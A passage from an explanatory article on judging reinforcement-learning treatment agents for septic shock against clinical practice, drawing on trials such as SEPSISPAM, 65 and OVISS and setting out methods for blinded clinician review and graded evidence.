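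Blood pressure targets have changed less. The SEPSISPAM trial (2014) found no benefit from a higher target in 776 patients with septic shock, although higher pressure might be expected to protect the organs better. Mortality at 28 days was 36.6% with a target mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 80 to 85 mmHg and 34.0% with 65 to 70, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2020, the 65 Trial tested a lower target of 60 to 65 in patients aged 65 or over. At 90 days, 41.0% had died, compared with 43.8% under usual care, again without a clear difference. The current guideline suggests the lower range for this age group. Someone testing an agent a decade ago might have counted every untreated MAP of 62 as an error.

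The guideline is also still changing. Prescott and colleagues issued 129 statements, 46 of them on matters the 2021 edition had not addressed. Anyone testing a policy against clinical expectation should therefore state which guideline they use and how strong the evidence is for each point. Disagreement with a strong recommendation backed by several trials is much more worrying than disagreement with a weak one.

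### Judging a divergence

When an agent departs from what doctors do, someone has to decide whether it has made an error or found something. Before anything else, it is worth counting the patients behind the recommendation, because a treatment that only six people received proves very little. If there are enough patients, four explanations remain:

| Explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the data | Simulated patients leave intensive care while on a vasopressor | Trace the recommendation to the raw records, correct the suspected fault, retrain, and see whether the recommendation changes |
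| Confounding | The agent withholds treatment from the patients with the highest SOFA scores | Check whether treated and untreated patients in the same state already differed before treatment, for instance in last week's creatinine |
| Missing context | The agent expects a man with untreated lung cancer to survive | Let reviewers read the full notes, add the fact that explains the doctor's choice to the state, and retrain |
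| Possible discovery | The agent starts a drug earlier than doctors do | Write down the expected benefit in advance, check it in other hospitals, then run a randomised trial |

These tests can mislead. Retraining may leave the recommendation unchanged because the data contain a second fault. A reviewer who knows whether the patient survived can nearly always find something in the notes to justify the doctor's choice, so reviewers should read the notes without knowing the outcome.

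OVISS, a study of when to give vasopressin in septic shock, is probably the best candidate for a discovery so far. Doctors add vasopressin when norepinephrine isn't enough. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the agent recommended starting it earlier and in more patients than doctors did, at a lower norepinephrine dose and a lower organ-failure score. The Bottom Line's appraisal, *OVISS*, reports that patients whose doctors had started vasopressin when the agent would have had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If mortality were otherwise 40%, that would lower it to about 35%.

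The analysis tried to reduce confounding by using weights to balance the recorded differences between these patients and the others, but weights can't balance differences that nobody recorded. For example, a unit that starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner. The comparison also includes only patients who received vasopressin, so it provides evidence about when to start the drug but no direct evidence about giving it to more patients, which the agent also recommends.

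Every patient in the OVISS comparison received usual care, some of which happened to match the agent's timing. The CHEST Physician headline nonetheless says that earlier vasopressin reduced mortality, and the article compares the result with usual care. Natalie Achamallah, the critical care physician quoted in the article, says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. A study of early vasopressin in patients with cirrhosis found no association with lower mortality at seven days, although those patients may respond differently. A randomised trial of the agent's timing would be worth running.

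Researchers usually apply tests like these only when an agent's recommendation surprises them. But faulty data and confounding can also produce recommendations that look right. Running the same tests on a random sample of cases where the agent and clinicians agree would show how often this happens.

### What agreement is good for

There is still a good case for keeping an agent close to what doctors do. Wanjari's penalty relies on a simple mathematical argument for it. Suppose neither the true value nor the agent's estimate changes by more than L for each unit of distance between one combination of patient and treatment and another. Suppose also that the estimate is off by at most ε for the combinations in the records. Then at a distance d from the nearest recorded combination,

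error ≤ ε + 2Ld.

On the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to 100, with ε = 2 and L = 5, the error is at most 7 points (3.5 percentage points of mortality) at a distance of 0.5 and at most 32 points (16 percentage points) at a distance of 3. An agent that recommends unfamiliar treatments can therefore be very wrong without anyone being able to tell from the records. However, confounding limits this argument because it can make ε large even for treatments that doctors give every day.

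This argument supports recommending treatments that some doctors have given to similar patients, which is a weaker requirement than matching the doctor in each case. In the earlier example, the policy that always gave the large amount of fluid agreed with doctors only 30% of the time, but the 30% of patients in that state who had received that treatment provided plenty of evidence to judge it by. The number of similar patients who received the recommended treatment is therefore more useful than agreement, and researchers can report it for every state.

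Checking for agreement with basic expectations also catches gross errors. An agent that regularly leaves a MAP below 55 untreated, or cuts treatment as lactate rises, needs investigation before anyone funds a trial. But the check doesn't help much in choosing between agents that pass it. The thesis *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared behaviour cloning with two offline reinforcement learning methods. All three policies gave more vasopressor at low pressures and less at high ones, and the uncertainty ranges of their estimated values overlapped. Nothing in the evaluation showed which of these plausible policies would be best for patients.

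### Better ways to ask clinicians

The simplest way to make clinicians' judgment stronger evidence is to have them write down their expectations before they see any output. For each case, they would list the treatments they consider acceptable, the one they prefer and how sure they are. The panel in Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 experiment did something close to this by rating every option without seeing the system's advice. Unlike checking for a match with the recorded treatment, rating every option also allows for more than one good answer.

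Clinicians can also predict how the agent should respond to a change. They might say that the vasopressor dose should rise by at least one level when MAP falls from 70 to 55 and nothing else changes. The blood pressure audit by Ren and Liao tested a similar expectation. Anyone can check such a prediction, and clinicians can't adjust it afterwards to fit what the agent did.

The next improvement is to blind the reviewers. They would see two treatments for the same patient, one from the doctor and one from the agent, and choose the better one without knowing which was which. Some pairs should come from two different doctors. If reviewers prefer one doctor's choice to another's as strongly as they prefer doctors to the agent, the agent's choices are within the normal range of practice. The clinical narratives study used this type of comparison to check the language model that scored its discharge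 summaries. The model's agreement with clinicians was 0.910, almost the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other.

Researchers can also plant faults to find out whether the reviewers notice errors at all. They might mix in recommendations from a version of the agent that reads high blood pressure as low, or attach one patient's explanation to another patient's recommendation. Suppose reviewers object to 60% of the planted faults, 10% of treatments that a separate panel considers sound, and 24% of the agent's real recommendations. If a fraction p of the real recommendations are faulty, then

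0.24 = 0.60p + 0.10(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.28. More than a quarter of the recommendations would be faulty, although reviewers accepted 76% of them. The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, and since subtle faults are harder to spot, the true figure could be higher. If reviewers objected to the planted faults no more often than to sound treatments, their approval would tell us nothing.

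### Where plausibility fits among other evidence

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the evidence for a treatment agent into six levels. Each level depends on the ones below it but doesn't replace them. The first two columns of the table follow Zhao, and the third lists what clinicians' judgment could contribute at each level.

| Level | Question | What clinicians can contribute |
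|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model describe the real decision? | Whether the state, treatments, time steps and reward make medical sense |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Which unrecorded reasons lead doctors to treat or withhold treatment |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Sensible standard treatments to compare it with |
| Stress testing | Does it still work when conditions change? | Dangerous scenarios and predicted responses |
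| Prospective study | Does it help in practice? | Their actual decisions with and without the advice |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Reports of errors, and reasons for overriding the advice |

Clinicians are most useful at the first two levels, where they know things that the data don't contain. But developers usually consult them much later, when the agent is finished and clinicians can only judge whether its output looks right. Zhao warns that a plausible explanation after the fact isn't evidence of causal faithfulness. At the level of estimation, a doctor's approval can't replace outcome data, because the doctor hasn't seen what would have happened under the other treatment either.

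Zhao also treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a measure of how much of the policy remains untested. By that measure, a policy that agrees with clinicians on 90% of decisions is mostly familiar care, and a trial needs to test the other 10%. Any benefit or new harm compared with current practice has to come from those decisions.
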